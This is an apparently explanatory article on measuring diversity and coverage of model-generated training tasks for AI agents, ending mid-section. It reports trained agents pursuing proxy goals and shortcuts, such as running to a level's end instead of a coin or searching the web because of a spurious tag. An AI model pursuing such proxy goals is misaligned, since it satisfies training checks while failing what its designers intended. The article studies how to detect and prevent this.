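# Measuring the Diversity and Coverage of Generated Training Tasks

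## What is being measured, and why does it matter?

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools, reads the results and continues until it finishes a job. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and an update makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. This requires many tasks, and people write them slowly, so developers increasingly have language models write them instead. The resulting collections contain hundreds or thousands of tasks, most of which no one has read. Metrics of diversity, coverage and novelty summarise such a collection by measuring how much its tasks differ from each other, how much of a domain they cover, and how far a new task is from the existing ones.

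Training now relies heavily on generated tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used no new algorithm in post-training, and credits essentially all of the gains from that stage to the scale, diversity and verifiability of its generated tasks and environments. Because it credits all three together, the share due to diversity remains unknown.

### How a model writes a task, and what training does with it

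*ProgAgent* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical production line. The steps below come from that paper, but the library in them is an invented example.

1. A language model proposes a scenario of 20 to 50 words from one of 23 domains. Say a library wants to chase its overdue books.
2. A second model writes a script that fills a database and a folder of files. Here that might mean tables of members and loans, plus a memo exempting anyone under sixteen from fines.
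3. The same model writes the tools through which the agent may touch the data, such as one that looks up a member and one that lists loans. The agent can call these tools but cannot see their code.
4. It writes the instruction, which states the goal and the output the agent must deliver.
5. It writes the reward check, a script that inspects the agent's final answer and the final state of the data. The script returns 1 if the work meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. The model also writes a reference solution, and repairs the task until that solution earns full marks.

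A separate agent then solves each task its own way and looks for mismatches between the instruction and the check. Finally, the team ran a strong model eight times on every task, at four database sizes, and kept a task only if the success rate was above zero and below 80% at every size. Of 250 candidates, 215 survived. The order of the steps can vary. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write the tasks before the database, but the steps are much the same.

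The model first learns to imitate a teacher model's solutions, then trains by reinforcement learning. At each of 150 updates, it makes 16 attempts at each of 32 tasks, or 76,800 attempts in all. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a common formula for turning rewards into an update. Each attempt gets an advantage, A = (r − μ) / σ, where r is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all attempts at the same task. The formula also includes a small constant to prevent division by zero. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each pass gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update then makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely.

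That calculation doesn't account for why an attempt passed, so anything the four passes have in common and the twelve failures lack becomes a little more probable, whether or not the designer intended it.

A task is one problem for an agent: an instruction, a starting state and a check that sets the reward. Developers largely agree on this definition. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) lists an instruction, an initial environment and evaluation criteria, while DeepSeek lists a problem, an environment and a verification system. The environment is the world where tasks take place, with its data, tools and rules. Li, Jin and colleagues formally define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a rule for what the agent observes, and a reward function with a discount on later rewards. Counting the reward check as part of the task is convenient because one library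 can host many tasks, each with its own check. The generator is the model or program that writes the tasks and environments.

DeepSeek trains its model to write better tasks, using difficulty and correctness as the reward. Both are properties of a single task. A person could read every task in a set, approve each one, and still miss that they are all alike, so the set as a whole needs its own measures.

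### Diversity, coverage and novelty

Diversity is how much the members of a set differ from one another. Computing it requires a distance between tasks, and the simplest score is the average distance over all pairs. Coverage is the fraction of items on a stated list of possibilities that at least one task in the set touches. Novelty is how far a single new task is from the archive, the stored collection of earlier tasks. It can be measured, for instance, as the distance to the nearest task in the archive.

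Researchers use "diversity" more loosely than this. Li, Jin and colleagues define it as broad and non-redundant coverage of task types, states, tools and language. This definition combines breadth and non-redundancy, but a set of tasks can have one without the other.

Take four tasks:

- in a builders' merchant's database, find the cheapest roofing slate;
- in a library's, find the loan that is longest overdue;
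- in a clinic's, find the vaccine batch that expires first;
- in a music school's, find the pupil who has missed the most lessons.

The four tasks have almost no subject matter in common, so their diversity is high when distance is based on subject. Suppose the designer wants agents that can query a database, send an email, edit a file, book an appointment and make a payment. The set covers one of these five skills, so its coverage is 20%. Novelty depends on which tasks came before. All four tasks are new compared with an archive of coding problems, but none is very new compared with an archive that already includes tasks about a timber yard, a video shop, a pharmacy and a dance school, even though the diversity of the four is the same in both cases.

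Four tasks set at a single library desk, one each for querying, emailing, editing and booking, would reverse the pattern in the first two scores. Coverage would be 80%, and diversity by subject would be much lower.

Calling a task set "diverse" means little without naming the distance, list or archive used to measure its diversity. A further problem concerns what the agent learns from the set.

### The coin at the end of the level

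CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a version of it. The agent received a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and no other reward. A program generated the levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a few routes. But in every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level therefore earned the same reward, so no amount of training on those levels could distinguish the two goals.

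Then the experimenters moved the coin to a random accessible spot. The agent still ran and jumped with skill. It generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. (It did pick the coin up somewhat more often than an agent to which coins were invisible would have, so the neglect was not total.)

This is goal misgeneralization: a trained agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations, even though the training reward was correct. The wrong goal is a proxy goal, one that calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. The coin's position is an incidental feature, a property of the training tasks that isn't part of what the designer wants the agent to learn. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or flails. An agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can do much more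 damage than one that flails.

Langosco and colleagues suggest two preconditions for this failure. The first is a proxy that tracks the intended goal in training but not later. The second is training levels varied enough to teach robust skills, since an agent without them merely memorises action sequences and fails outright on anything new. The CoinRun levels already varied in layout and difficulty, but the researchers conclude that a different kind of diversity was needed. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels varied the one feature that mattered and greatly reduced the error.

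It is also hard to tell from the training levels which proxy an agent will learn, because "go right" and "go to the wall" fit those levels equally well. The team built test levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through, and in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it kept going right. Yet the part of the same network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so the network had learned two different proxies from the same regularity.

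Researchers have since worked on a larger scale. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers more than 100 training pipelines and tests each resulting agent in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. It treats goal generalisation as a problem of predicting, from an agent's training, what the agent will pursue in other environments. Researchers still don't understand well how a sequence of training stages affects what the agent pursues.

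### One generator, one set of habits

The experimenters in CoinRun fixed the coin's position on purpose, but a generator can produce similar regularities without anyone choosing them. In ProgAgent, one model proposed all the scenarios and another built all the tasks, so any pattern the second model tended to repeat could appear throughout the 215 tasks. The pipeline adds another regularity by keeping only tasks whose reference solution earns full marks. Every remaining task is therefore solvable, and the agent presumably gets little practice at recognising impossible ones. *OS-Helix* (2026), on agents that operate desktop computers, reports that writing tasks mainly from a model's prior knowledge tends to produce "generic, repetitive instruction patterns". Its remedy is to explore the actual environment before writing the instruction.

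Such habits can be strong. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories by giving four current models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, five near-identical requests like "Write a story", 1,000 times each. The word "lighthouse" appears in 51.2% of the stories, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name Elias in 26.5%, and 88.3% contain at least one of 11 words. Elias is about 900 times as frequent in these stories as in contemporary novels.

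The frequency of lighthouse stories in the training data does not explain why the models write so many. One of the four models comes from a family with public training data, and only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in that family's later training stages contain any of the 11 words. Someone who had read all of the training data would not have predicted the lighthouse. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training against adult content and copyrighted characters pushes models towards the safest material, but they did not test this.

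The stories show that a generator can have a very strong tendency that is not noticeable in any single output. A model is likely to give a default answer when asked only for a story, and task generators usually get more direction than that, although Hamilton and Mimno saw similar behaviour with more complex prompts. A lighthouse in half of a training set would also probably be harmless, because no reward depends on it, whereas the coin's position did harm because an agent could earn the reward by relying on it.

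Generated tasks show the same narrowness. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla (2025), in *Enhancing Diversity of LLM-Generated Educational Tasks*, had a model write 50 Python exercises for each of 20 combinations of theme and programming concept. With plain prompts, the 50 amounted to about 8 distinct usable exercises by an automated count. Prompting the model to brainstorm about the theme before thinking about the programming raised the figure to about 12.

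Adding a second generator may bring in much less variety than one would hope. The best-known evidence comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which put each of 100 open-ended requests to each model 50 times. It compared the answers by embedding, a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that similar texts lie close together. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point the same way, and values near 0 mean that the texts are unrelated. Within a single model, the average similarity of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it averaged 0.71 to 0.82.

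The size of the effect is in dispute. Jiang and colleagues compare their figures with randomly paired answers, which have a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2, but they concede in a revised version that this is not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, built a fairer baseline from pairs of answers that respond to the same request but express different ideas. These pairs have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceed 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains, but a good part of the apparent sameness comes from answering the same request. Nobody has yet measured how similar people's answers to the same requests would be.

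Plain counting gives the more convincing evidence here. Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 newer models write metaphors about time and labelled what each answer compared time to. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% included a river. A count like this needs no baseline to show that a set relies heavily on one idea. But someone has to choose what to count, and for a set of agent tasks nobody knows in advance which idea will be repeated.

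The script that fills each of the four databases might write a few hundred rows of filler first and add the row with the right answer last. An agent could then earn a reward of 1 on all four tasks either by comparing the prices, dates or absences, or by reading off the bottom row. The distance between subjects, the tool count and the distance to the archive would stay the same, because none of them depends on where the answer sits. Li, Jin and colleagues warn that agents may overfit to surface patterns when environments are too homogeneous, and they describe the study of how to evaluate diversity as still preliminary. The answer's position is a surface pattern too, but it occurs here in a set that looks diverse. The question for each metric is therefore whether a set can score as diverse when its tasks share a feature that misleads the agent.

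## What must a metric notice to warn of a wrong goal?

Suppose a company wants an agent that finds paperwork, and a generator writes 1,000 tasks for it. Each task gives the agent a folder of invoices and describes the one to fetch, such as the bill from the roofer who mended the gutter. Fetching that invoice earns a reward of 1, and fetching any other earns 0. The suppliers, sums, layouts and wording all vary. In set A, the right invoice is always the newest in the folder. Set B is identical except that the dates in 200 tasks are changed so that the right invoice is an older one.

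In set A, an agent can earn every reward either by reading the description or by ignoring it and taking the newest file. In set B, taking the newest file fails 200 times and earns an average reward of 0.8. The sets look almost the same, but only training on B favors an agent that reads the description. A metric that warns of wrong goals must therefore score A and B differently. We call this pair of sets INVOICE.

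### Tasks that tell two goals apart

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formally defined this difference. Their tasks are mazes, which they call levels. A policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, has two expected scores on each task, one under the intended goal and one under the proxy goal.

- A task is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal.
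- A task is distinguishing, with margin C, if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible score under the intended goal.

The distinguishing share α is the fraction of training tasks that are distinguishing, and β is the same fraction among the tasks the agent meets after training. The agent is most likely to learn a wrong goal when α is close to 0, and a wrong goal does the most harm when β is close to 1.

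The definition is deliberately one-sided, because it only matters whether training penalises the proxy goal. The words "at least one" also matter. Suppose a mouse is meant to find cheese but may have learned to head for the top left corner, and the maze has walls sealing off that corner. No route reaches the corner, so all routes are equally good by the proxy goal. The maze counts as distinguishing because at least one of those routes misses the cheese, even though some corner-seeking mice would find it by chance.

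In INVOICE, α for the rule "take the newest" is 0 in set A and 20% in set B. If the right file is also the only PDF in every folder, α for the rule "take the PDF" is 0 in both sets. A set of tasks has a separate α for every possible proxy goal, whereas a diversity score is usually one number for the whole set.

Reading a sample is the obvious way to look for distinguishing tasks, and the arithmetic is discouraging. If a reviewer draws n tasks at random from a large set, the chance of meeting at least one distinguishing task is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. Setting that to 95% gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α). At α = 20%, as in set B, 14 tasks are enough. At 1% the reviewer must read 299, so about 300, and at 0.1% nearly 3,000. (If the whole set has only 1,000 tasks, about 260 will do at 1%, because nobody reads the same task twice.)

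The reviewer must also recognise the task when they see it. A folder in which the right invoice is three weeks old looks ordinary to someone who hasn't thought of the newest-file rule. A reviewer who reads 300 tasks and finds nothing can conclude only that α is probably below 1%, which may still be enough to matter or far too little.

### How rare is too rare?

Training never finds exactly the best policy. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and training ends with a policy whose average score is within ε of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that if α ≤ ε, at least one such policy pursues the proxy goal after training and falls short of the best score under the intended goal by more than βC.

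The short proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy goal on every task, and does so in the harmful way on every distinguishing task.

1. On non-distinguishing training tasks it loses nothing, by definition.
2. On distinguishing training tasks it loses at most 1 each, and these make up a fraction α.
3. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is at most ε, so training may stop at this policy.
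4. After training it loses more than C on a fraction β of tasks and nothing on the others, so it loses more than βC on average.

With α = 1%, ε = 2%, β = 90% and C = 0.5, such an agent comes within 0.01 of a perfect training score and then loses more than 0.45 in use. In set A of INVOICE, α is 0, so the newest-file rule remains even after flawless training. In set B, it remains only if training stops at least 0.2 short of the best score.

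The theorem shows that a bad policy is possible, but not whether training will find it. It also doesn't guarantee safety once α exceeds ε. A policy that always takes the harmful route loses more than αC in training, so training to within ε is sure to exclude it only when αC is at least ε. With the figures above, α must be at least 4%. Even then, an agent could follow the proxy in some distinguishing tasks and the intended goal in others.

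How training behaves in practice is an empirical matter, and the same team tested it in three families of maze, each on a 13 × 13 grid:

- **Cheese in the corner.** The mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. The proxy goal is the corner.
- **Cheese on a dish.** The cheese usually sits on a dish. The proxy goal is the dish.
- **Keys and chests.** The mouse earns 1 for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Most training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting keys greedily costs little. The distinguishing ones have 10 keys and 3 chests. The proxy goal treats keys as valuable in themselves.

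They varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested each agent on 256 mazes drawn from the distinguishing generator. The ordinary training method, domain randomisation, draws fresh mazes from a fixed mixture and is the closest analogue to training an agent on a fixed mix of generated tasks.

Domain randomisation produced agents with the wrong goal until α reached about 10% in the corner and key mazes, though 1% was enough to prevent this in the dish mazes. The failures came from the agents' goals rather than a lack of skill, since the same agents did well in ordinary mazes and scored highly on the proxy goal in the distinguishing ones.

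Placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun levels helped, but this was the smallest share above zero that Langosco and colleagues tried, so the result doesn't establish 2% as the minimum needed. The definition of α doesn't explain the tenfold difference between 1% and 10%.

Part of the explanation is how prominent the proxy is to the agent. The mouse sees the maze as a stack of grids, one for walls, one for its own position, and so on. In the main dish experiments, six identical grids marked the dish and only one marked the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then varied the number of dish grids. With only one, every training method was fairly robust even at small α. Extra copies made domain randomisation much more likely to go wrong. The mazes and α were the same throughout, so no score computed from the mazes could have predicted the difference.

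Longer training can also help. In the dish mazes, domain randomisation at α = 0.1% gradually stopped going wrong when training continued past the usual 200 million steps, as one would expect if longer training lowers ε. At smaller values of α, it still did worse than most of the alternatives described below, even after 1.5 billion steps.

Runs with language models offer far fewer chances to learn from a rare task. The ProgAgent run made only 4,800 draws from its tasks, so with α at 1%, about 48 would pick a distinguishing task. Some of those 48 might have no effect. If all 16 attempts at a task take the newest invoice and earn 0, the advantage of each is 0 and the draw doesn't change the agent. The more consistently an agent takes a shortcut, the more often this will happen.

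How far the feature moves also matters. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of each level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in a level. In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner and enlarged the region step by step. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. A little variation was enough to break the positional habit in CoinRun but not in the maze, so checking only that the position varies would be too weak.

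### Letting the agent's losses pick the tasks

Searching for high-regret tasks can raise the share of distinguishing tasks even when the proxy goal is unknown. Regret is the best achievable score on a task minus the score the agent actually gets. For a corner-seeking mouse, regret is zero when the cheese is in the corner and high when it is elsewhere. A program that searches for high-regret mazes will therefore tend to collect the distinguishing ones as long as the mouse ignores the cheese.

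The corresponding training objective, minimax expected regret, is to find the policy whose regret is smallest on whichever mixture of tasks is worst for it. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) describes this as a two-player game in which one player chooses tasks and the other learns to solve them. If the game reaches an equilibrium and the rewards meet certain conditions, the learner can solve every solvable task.

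Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues applies the idea to wrong goals. Any policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum also scores within ε of the best possible under the intended goal, whatever mixture of tasks it meets later. This bound does not depend on the share α. If the agent can see which task it is in, a single policy can act optimally in every task, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε on every mixture, including the later one.

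The guarantee holds only if the program that chooses tasks can reach the distinguishing ones, the reward is correct on those tasks, and the agent sees the whole task. When the agent sees only part of the task, two tasks that look alike may require different actions, so some regret is unavoidable and the guarantee weakens accordingly. The weaker guarantee is the one that applies to an agent in a generated office, because it sees only what its tools return.

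The experiments compared two methods of finding mazes on which the agent's regret is high. Robust prioritised level replay keeps a store of 4,096 mazes, estimates the agent's regret on each, and retains those with the highest estimates. ACCEL also makes random edits to stored mazes, such as moving a wall, and keeps the edited versions that score high. The experiments tested each method with two estimates of regret. One treats the agent's highest score so far on a maze as the best achievable. The other computes the true optimum with a graph algorithm, which is possible only because mazes are simple.

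In the corner mazes, every regret-based method stayed robust when distinguishing mazes made up 1% of the underlying mixture (α = 1%), while domain randomisation failed. ACCEL with the true optimum was highly robust in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to one maze in 100,000. This is because, in nearly all cases, distinguishing mazes were far more common among the stored mazes than in the underlying mixture.

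There were several failures.

- Each of the weaker methods had some share below which it failed. Level replay can only replay what it has already drawn, so very rare mazes may never enter the store.
- In the key mazes, ACCEL with the estimated optimum did worse than domain randomisation. An agent rarely does well by luck in a maze with few chests, so the estimate of the best achievable score came out too low and the regret looked small.
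- Even some good agents had blind spots, particular positions where they missed the cheese.

The edits in these runs never turned an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one. When the team allowed edits that move the cheese, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing mazes even at α = 0. But someone had to decide to allow those edits. In INVOICE, the corresponding step would be to let the generator redate files.

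Picking the tasks with the lowest scores doesn't work as a substitute, because a low score may just mean that the task is impossible. When the team tried it in the corner mazes, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80% of the stored mazes for most mixtures, compared with a baseline of around 18%. The agents trained this way did badly even in ordinary mazes.

Outside toy problems the true optimum is usually unknown, so *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) calls exact regret intractable in complex environments. It uses learnability instead, which favours tasks that the agent solves some of the time but has not mastered. Nobody had studied learnability as a defence against wrong goals when Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote. It may be a weak one, because an agent that has firmly learned a shortcut fails nearly every attempt at a task that distinguishes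 the shortcut from the intended goal, and learnability would rank that task low.

Regret is easy to compute for generated agent tasks if the pipeline keeps only tasks whose reference solution earns full marks. The best achievable score is then 1, so regret is one minus the agent's pass rate. A reviewer could start with the tasks that a capable agent keeps failing. Many of these will be hard, and some will have faulty checks, so someone still has to find out why the agent fails. Regret also depends on the agent as well as the task. It can't be measured on a set that no agent has attempted, and in set A of INVOICE it would be 0 on every task for an agent that takes the newest file.

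### Situations that arise only during a task

Shah and colleagues give an example in which variety was missing, but not from the tasks as written. The agent moves on a 14 × 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. Collecting an apple gives a reward of 1, and collecting a shield gives no reward. If a monster catches the agent without a shield, the reward is −1. If the agent has a shield, the monster and the shield both disappear. The best plan is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once they are gone.

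The team trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps and others on 100 or 200, then tested them all for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields does about as well as one that prefers them only under threat. The 25-step agents kept gathering shields after the last monster had gone, and collected fewer apples than the 200-step agents. They still collected a fair number, so their behavior fell between the two goals. The 100-step agents had seen grids without monsters during training, and behaved almost identically to the 200-step agents.

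More varied training corrected the goal. But the short and long episodes began from the same kind of grid, with the same objects, rules and rewards, so any metric computed from the starting state, the instruction or the check would have given the two training sets the same score. Telling them apart would have required a record of the situations the agents reached.

### Constant and confounded features

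An incidental feature can mislead an agent in two ways. It may be constant across all training tasks, like the date rank of the right invoice in set A or the presence of monsters in the first 25 steps. Or it may be confounded with something else, meaning that both vary across the set but not independently.

Training tasks share too many constant features to list them all. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic for a user who always met friends in restaurants. The assistant might learn to book restaurants rather than to arrange what the user prefers, and no training task would show the difference because none included a pandemic. They also give cheap clean water and the absence of a major world war as examples of features that stay fixed in training. Most such features are harmless, but it is hard to anticipate which ones will matter, and a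 metric can only check the features that someone has listed.

Confounded features are easier to overlook because each one varies as it should on its own. In a second constructed example, two generators each write 1,000 tasks, using two industries (a library and a clinic) and two tools (a database query and an email). One generator produces all four combinations of industry and tool, while the other only pairs the library with the database query and the clinic with the email.

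| Number of tasks | Crossed set | Matched set |
|---|---|---|
| Library, database | 250 | 500 |
| Library, email | 250 | 0 |
| Clinic, database | 250 | 0 |
| Clinic, email | 250 | 500 |

We call this pair TWO-BY-TWO. Each set has 500 tasks per industry and 500 per tool, so both sets cover every industry and tool on the lists. In the matched set, an agent can choose the right tool from the industry alone, without considering what the user wants. That shortcut fails on half the tasks in the crossed set (α = 50%) and on none in the matched set (α = 0).

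Mutual information measures the difference. It is the number of bits that one feature reveals about another:

I = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

In the crossed set, every pair has probability 1/4, which is the product of 1/2 and 1/2, so each logarithm and the total are 0. In the matched set, the two pairs that occur each have probability 1/2, which is twice that product, so each logarithm is 1 and the total is 1 bit. This is the most information that two evenly split features can share.

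In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents on a set of this kind, with 500 factual questions, for which web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, for which running Python code helps. In one run, they put a meaningless tag, made to look like a web-index label, in front of every factual question and no mathematics problem, so the tag and the question type shared 1 bit of mutual information. They then tested the agent on school mathematics problems from another benchmark, with and without the tag. It called web search on 40.1% of the tagged problems and 0.9% of the untagged ones. For an agent trained without the tag, the two rates differed by only 1.4 percentage points.

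Accuracy was similar with the tag (83.0%) and without it (84.4%), because an agent can search needlessly, ignore the results and still solve the problem. Checking only the final answer would therefore barely have revealed the habit. A tagged mathematics problem also barely qualifies as distinguishing, since the needless search lowers the reward very little. The definition of α covers only shortcuts that can lower the reward.

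One bit of mutual information did not always produce a shortcut. When Yang and colleagues marked the mathematics problems with code-like cues instead, the agents showed no meaningful increase in needless Python use on factual questions. During training, the agents' accuracy on the factual task had risen from about 45% to 75%, but they had hardly improved at mathematics. The team concludes that an agent learns to associate a cue with a tool only once it uses that tool competently. The cue's meaning matters too. Code-like cues on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, while cues that suggest searching raised them by as much as 39.2. The imbalance in the tasks was the same in every case. A metric that detects it can show that a shortcut is available, but the tasks alone don't determine whether an agent will take it.

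The same uncertainty applies when two features of the goal both stay constant during training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, agents trained to reach objects such as a red cross generally followed shape more than colour.

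Preferences from a first stage of training also persisted through a second stage with a different target. When the two targets shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could significantly change what the agent ended up pursuing. So two agents can train on the same tasks and end up with different goals. Language models go through several stages of training before they see a set like INVOICE, so the tasks in that set only partly determine their goals.

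### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Research on image recognition has a pair of measures that correspond roughly to constant and confounded features. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, compare a training distribution p with a test distribution q. They consider features z that do not determine the correct label y, such as the colour of an aeroplane. Some of these features occur in only one of the two distributions; call that group S. The others occur in both; call that group T. The two measures are

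D_div = ½ ∫_S | p(z) − q(z) | dz

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √( p(z) q(z) ) Σ_y | p(y | z) − q(y | z) | dz

Diversity shift grows with the amount of data whose features are new or have vanished. Correlation shift grows when familiar features go with different labels than before, and the square root in its formula reduces the weight of features that are rare in either distribution. Both measures range from 0 to 1.

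In the constructed examples, suppose the right invoice in real folders is an older one half the time. An older invoice is never the answer in set A, so S contains only the value "older invoice" and diversity shift is ½ × |0 − 0.5| = 0.25. An older invoice is sometimes the answer in set B, so diversity shift there is 0.

For TWO-BY-TWO, let z be the industry and y the tool the task calls for, and suppose that real work is fully crossed. An agent trained on the matched set has seen both industries, so diversity shift is 0. In each industry, the probabilities of the two tools change from 1 and 0 to ½ and ½, a total change of 1. Correlation shift is then ½ × (½ × 1 + ½ × 1) = 0.5. An agent trained on the crossed set would face no shift of either kind.

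The division between diversity shift and correlation shift depends on what one counts as a feature. If "an email task at a library" is a single feature, then it is new to the matched set, and the same mismatch is measured as a diversity shift of 0.25 with no correlation shift.

More general measures of distance can miss correlation shift. Ye and colleagues built sets of red and green handwritten digits and varied how strongly colour went with the digit's label in the test set, while leaving the training set alone. Their estimate of correlation shift fell from 0.67 to 0. Over the same range, the earth mover's distance, which measures how much one would have to move one cloud of data to turn it into the other, fell only from 0.08 to 0.06. Maximum mean discrepancy, another standard distance, stayed between 0.00 and 0.01, but jumped to 1.00 when blue digits appeared in the test set. It hardly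 responded to changes in how colour and label were paired, which is worrying for any metric that treats a set of tasks as a cloud of points and measures its spread.

Estimating either shift requires a sample from q. The team trains a network to tell training examples from test examples, then compares how the network's learned features are distributed in each. A developer with 1,000 newly generated tasks has a sample from p but, at best, a guess at q. Using more tasks from the same generator as the test sample would not help, because p and q would then be equal and both shifts would be 0 for both set A and set B. From the training tasks alone, the developer can compute whether a given feature varies and whether it varies independently of the others, but only if someone has recorded that feature.

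## What do word-overlap scores measure?

Word-overlap scores measure how often the same words, or runs of words, recur across tasks. A program can count words directly, so nobody has to record the wording by hand. Papers on generated data routinely report these scores.

### Counting repeated words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. "Book a room" contains two 2-grams, or bigrams: "book a" and "a room". The simplest score is

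distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

*A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) proposed distinct-n for chatbots. One chatbot, trained on film subtitles, gave "I don't know" or one of three other stock replies 32% of the time. The paper divided the number of distinct n-grams by the total number of words, whereas later papers such as *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) divide by the total number of n-grams. A higher score means more variety.

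Self-BLEU adapts a score from machine translation. BLEU compares a text with one or more reference texts:

BLEU = b × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the fraction of the text's n-grams that also occur in the references, and b lowers the score of texts shorter than the references. *Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) scored each text in a set using all the others as references, then averaged the scores. A lower average means the set is more varied.

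Self-repetition counts only longer runs of words. For each 4-gram i in a text, let Nᵢ be the number of other texts that contain it. The text's score is log(1 + Σ Nᵢ), and the set's score is the average over its texts.

The compression ratio is the size of the whole set as a plain text file divided by its size after compression. The usual program, gzip, replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to the earlier copy, so more repetitive text has a higher ratio. But gzip searches only about the last 32,000 characters, so it can miss a phrase that appears once in every task if each task comes with a long database.

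Take three instructions:

- Use the app to book a room
- Use the app to pay a bill
- Use the app to edit a file

Each instruction has six bigrams, for a total of 18. "Use the", "the app" and "app to" occur three times each and the other nine occur once, so there are 12 different bigrams and distinct-2 is 12/18, or 0.67. For self-BLEU, the first instruction shares with the others five of its seven words, three of its six bigrams, two of its five trigrams and one of its four 4-grams. The instructions are the same length, so b is 1 and the score is (5/7 × 3/6 × 2/5 × 1/4)^(1/4) = 0.43. The other two instructions have the same overlap counts, so self-BLEU for the set is also 0.43.

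Now take three others:

- Book a room
- Reserve us some meeting space
- Find somewhere we can meet

The three requests in the second set have no words in common, so distinct-2 is 1 and self-BLEU is 0, the best possible values. But all three are for the same booking, and one reward check could work for all of them. The first set contains three different tasks in one fixed format, and it is less diverse by both scores.

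### Paraphrases and fixed formats

Both errors occur in real data. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword the requests in ToolAce, a public set of tool-calling examples, without changing the correct tool calls. In samples of 1,793 requests, distinct-1, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, rose from 0.158 to 0.209, and the compression ratio fell from about 3.1 to 2.7. A new data set that the team had built with a method designed to increase diversity had a distinct-1 of 0.211. Rewording alone therefore raised ToolAce's distinct-1 almost to the level of the new data set, although the agent still had to make the same calls. Rewording a second public set, APIGen, left both scores practically unchanged.

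*Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026) found something similar with generated shopping queries. The search intents were the same under every prompt, and the prompts that specified sentence structure had the best scores on both distinct-2 and self-BLEU. Most of the other prompts barely changed distinct-2.

The opposite error appears in *Loyal Agents* (2026), which presents data for training agents to protect the interests of the people they act for. Its financial-advice queries have a higher self-BLEU than its other queries (0.020 versus 0.011). The paper attributes the difference to terms such as "risk tolerance" and "annual fee", which even a varied set of questions about investments would have to repeat.

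Very short texts cause further trouble. Greenstein and colleagues also scored lists of 20 currency values with a compression-based measure, on which a higher score means more diversity. A list of 20 different values, nearly all of them three-letter codes, scored 0.29, while a list in which 16 of the 20 values were "USD" scored 0.31. ToolAce's own list, half of it "USD", scored 0.36, probably because it also included longer strings such as "AUD to CAD". Counting the different values would have ranked the three lists correctly.

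### Length, cost and redundancy

A developer could report a dozen scores and learn little more than from three or four. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) compared the common scores on news summaries. Six language models summarised 500 articles from each of two collections, and the team scored these summaries, the original articles and human-written summaries.

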